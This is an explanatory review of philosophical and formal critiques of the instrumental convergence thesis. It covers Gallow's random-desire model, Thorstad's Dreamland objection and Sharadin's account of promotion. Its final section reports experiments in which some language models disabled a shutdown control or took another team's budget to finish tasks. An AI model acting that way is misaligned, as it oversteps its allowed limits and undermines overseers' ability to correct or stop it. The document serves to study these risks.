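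Convergent instrumental reasons support only general predictions, so even for a singleton, Bostrom's forecast of probes and nanotechnology is less secure than his forecast that it would want easily obtained resources and versatile manufacturing. Someone watching the cotton trade in 1780 could have guessed that manufacturers would want cheaper weaving, but probably not that they would get it from a loom slower than a good weaver, used with a machine that coated the yarn with flour.

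## Whether an agent would pursue what would be useful to it

Bostrom infers that many agents are likely to pursue certain goals because achieving them would be useful. As Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), this does not follow. He would find it useful to be a billionaire but is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might well fail. Something can be valuable to have but not rational to pursue, and only a claim about what is rational for an agent to pursue helps an observer predict what it will do.

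Gallow also imagines a superintelligent AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Suppose it can walk there and back in 20 minutes. A vehicle that cut the trip to 5 minutes would be worth having, but if the AI needed an hour to build one, you would get your milk 45 minutes later than if it had walked. Stopping to make itself more intelligent would delay the milk in the same way.

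The researcher Katja Grace made a related point in 2014, while playing devil's advocate against Bostrom's thesis. She argued that adults would benefit from being more intelligent but devote little effort to it, because other uses of their effort usually benefit them more. Predicting that an AI would prioritize enhancement requires knowing what else it could do, and nobody can be confident of having thought of all the alternatives. But human adults may be a poor guide to how much an AI could expect to gain from enhancement. They have few ways of raising their intelligence, whereas software can often run on faster hardware. People also put a lot of effort into learning when they are young and have decades to use what they learn.

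Some people have suggested to Gallow that the drawbacks of such improvements would be small enough for a superintelligence to pursue them anyway. He answers that a drawback is just something an agent does not want, so nobody who accepts the orthogonality thesis can assume that an unknown agent's drawbacks will be small. This is right about an agent that hates being altered, but less convincing about the time and materials an improvement takes. If an improvement takes a second, the pi calculator loses only a second's worth of digits, and most other agents would lose equally little. Bostrom also allows for drawbacks when he discusses intelligence and technology separately, so Gallow's criticism applies mainly to the general thesis, which leaves them out.

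### Desires drawn at random

Gallow represents an agent's unknown desires by giving each possible world, meaning each complete way things might turn out, a number that is higher the better that world would satisfy the agent's desires. He draws each number at random, independently of the others. Every number has the same expected value and is as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it. The agent always chooses the act with the highest expected utility. If it has n acts to choose from, Gallow counts an act as convergent if the agent has a better than 1 in n chance of choosing it. With more than two acts, this is a weaker requirement than Tarsney's, which is that the agent be more likely than not to pursue the goal.

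Gallow proves that, for any two acts, such an agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. Every set of desires has an equally probable mirror image, in which each world that was above average is below it by the same amount. If the original desires favour getting smarter over carrying on as before, their mirror image favours carrying on.

When an agent has three or more acts to choose from, some can be more likely than others to be the best, even if any two are equally likely to beat each other. Suppose an agent has two safe acts, each leading to one known outcome, and a gamble that leads to either of two other outcomes with equal chances. If the values of all four outcomes come from the same bell curve, the agent will choose the gamble about 30 per cent of the time and each safe act about 35 per cent. The gamble's expected utility is an average of two numbers, and averages tend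 to be less extreme, so the gamble is less often the best act (and less often the worst). If the gamble could lead to a great many outcomes, its expected utility would almost always be close to average. It would then be the best act only when both safe acts were below average, which happens a quarter of the time. Gallow calls this a bias towards acts that leave less to chance.

He thinks the bias, if anything, counts against cognitive enhancement, because an agent cannot know beforehand what it will choose once it is smarter. The results of new technology may be just as hard to foresee.

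But an agent can be confident that it will succeed even if it cannot foresee how. The pi calculator does not know which formula a smarter version of itself would discover, but it knows that it would probably get more digits. Gallow's model almost never produces an agent like this, because it assigns unrelated values to worlds in which different formulas are discovered. When he posted a draft of the paper, *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), on LessWrong, one commenter objected that agents can be expected to value similar worlds similarly.

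### Keeping options open

Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose a game lasts ten days and offers a different prize each day. The agent can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Each prize is equally likely to be the one it wants most, so an agent that knows what is coming will wait on the first day 90 per cent of the time.

How far this bias supports Bostrom depends on the situation. Intelligence and technology usually give an agent more to choose from, which supports his view, but Gallow denies that the bias favours survival or power as such. He imagines an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing can lead to more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to stay safe.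 The example works only because staying safe leaves the agent with nothing more to decide. Outside such games, an agent that stays alive generally has more decisions ahead of it.

The model does support one of the goals on Bostrom's list, goal-content integrity. In Gallow's simple case, an agent can either keep its present desires and then choose either of two prizes, or take on new desires that would make it choose the first prize. The agent keeps its desires in two of these three outcomes, so if each outcome is equally likely to be the best, it will keep them two-thirds of the time. This gives some support to Salib's argument that an AI might forgo improvements that put its goals at risk.

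### Plans that begin with better technology

Jeremy Gillen, another commenter on the draft, objected that a convergent goal is meant to put an agent in a better position to act later, which a comparison of single acts leaves out. He suggested a model in which a thousand numbers describe the world and the agent has a million turns. On each turn it can raise or lower one number by 0.01, or improve its technology so that each later change is 0.1. Raising a number by 1 would then take 11 turns, including the one spent on technology, instead of 100. Gillen thought it clear that most agents with random desires would improve their technology early.

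Gallow replied that his proof also covers whole plans, provided the agent chooses one at the start and sticks to it. For any two plans, the agent is still equally likely to prefer either one. Gillen accepted this but answered that this can be true even if almost all the best plans begin with "improve technology". He proposed defining convergence by the agent's first action instead of its whole plan.

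A small example shows that he is right about this. Suppose an agent can bring about any one of ten outcomes, whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution. It can reach eight of them only with a certain tool and the other two only without it. Any given outcome that needs the tool has a 50 per cent chance of being better than any given outcome that does not, as Gallow's proof requires. But each of the ten is equally likely to be the best, so the agent needs the tool to reach the best outcome 80 per cent of the time.

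Gallow had already noted that although more plans may begin by gaining power, such plans also leave more to chance. He did not know which bias would be stronger in Gillen's model. In the ten-outcome example, either can be. Suppose the tool is unreliable, so that each of the eight plans that use it has two equally likely outcomes that no other plan can produce. If the values come from a bell curve, the best plan then uses the tool about 69 per cent of the time. With four such outcomes for each of those plans, the figure is about 57 per cent, and with eight it is about 48 per cent.

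The result also depends on how one counts outcomes. Thorstad makes this criticism of a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which implies that, for most ways of assigning rewards, an agent does better by keeping more options open, and therefore by avoiding shutdown. He imagines adding a region called Dreamland, which an agent can never leave but contains a vast number of harmless states, such as counting sheep. By the theorem's logic, most agents would go there. Similarly, if each of the two outcomes without the tool had sixteen trivially different versions, the agent in the example would need the tool only 20 per cent of the time. A sophisticated agent would presumably value these versions about equally, but then counting outcomes would no longer be enough to predict what it will do.

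Such counts may matter little for real AI systems, because training does not draw goals at random. A commenter on Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary way to weight possible goals is by how likely actual training is to produce them. Gallow acknowledges in the paper that training an AI for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task, but he sets the point aside. He told his critics that random desires were the most charitable reading of Bostrom's thesis he could find, and asked what they would use instead. The orthogonality thesis does not require random desires, since it does not concern how likely each goal is. Training could make enhancement and better technology more attractive than random goals would if developers reward AIs for completing long and difficult projects, or less attractive if they reward AIs for finishing small errands quickly.

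### How far an agent would go

An agent may pursue something useful to it only within limits. Thorstad calls the claim about usefulness Goal Realization and the claim about pursuit Goal Pursuit. He adds a third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he does pursue it, in that he hopes to receive his monthly salary. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

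He is criticizing the argument that AIs will seek power over people, not the argument that they will seek cognitive enhancement or better technology. Many improvements in cognition or technology harm nobody. For example, an AI could look for a faster algorithm without taking anything from anyone, so even a scrupulous AI would have little reason to hold back. It would have more reason to if the improvement required most of a country's electricity.

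The bank example also depends on the agent having several goals. Bostrom's pi calculator has only one, and nothing in that goal would stop it from robbing a bank to pay for computers. Thorstad doubts that advanced AIs will be so single-minded. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The answer suggests that the model understood what people value, but it is weak evidence of what a far more capable agent would do.

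The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks whether such an agent would have a reason to act. On a widely held view, which he assumes, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of its goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. Bostrom's argument therefore needs an account of what promoting a goal is. Bostrom's wording suggests that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this leaves open what the act should be compared with. Building a vehicle makes you more likely to get milk soon than doing nothing would, but less likely than walking to the store would.

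Sharadin considers accounts of what it is to promote a goal that are based on probability or on "fit", roughly how closely the world matches what the agent wants. He argues that neither kind supports the claim that almost any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources, and that the same reasoning extends to extreme power or influence. His argument applies less to modest improvements, because a faster algorithm that required almost no resources would promote most goals on any plausible account.

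He also points out that philosophers have often used convergent reasons to reach more optimistic conclusions. On one common reading, Kant argued that people should sometimes help one another because anyone with limited strength and intelligence will at some point need help, whatever their goals. An agent that had greatly improved its intelligence and technology might no longer have that reason to cooperate.

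### Evidence from AI systems

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 directly tests whether AI agents seek more intelligence or better tools, unprompted, as a means to another goal. The closest, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), gave ten models seven workplace computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. When the rules permitted it, they took it in about 8 per cent of runs if it would help with the task and in under 1 per cent if it would not, which suggests that usefulness was part of the reason. But the task most like seeking better tools, in which a model could run a job from a higher-priority account, was one of four that together produced only 13 of the 86 cases. *When LLMs Modify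 Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape their behaviour. The models chose to stop in 15 of 18 runs when they had no assigned goal, but in only 7 of 18 when told to create a better version of themselves. Because the experiment offered them self-modification, it could not show whether they would seek it out as a means to another goal. The agent in *SelfSearch* (2026) rewrites its own code because researchers set it that task, and models that carry out AI research for their developers are also doing assigned work.
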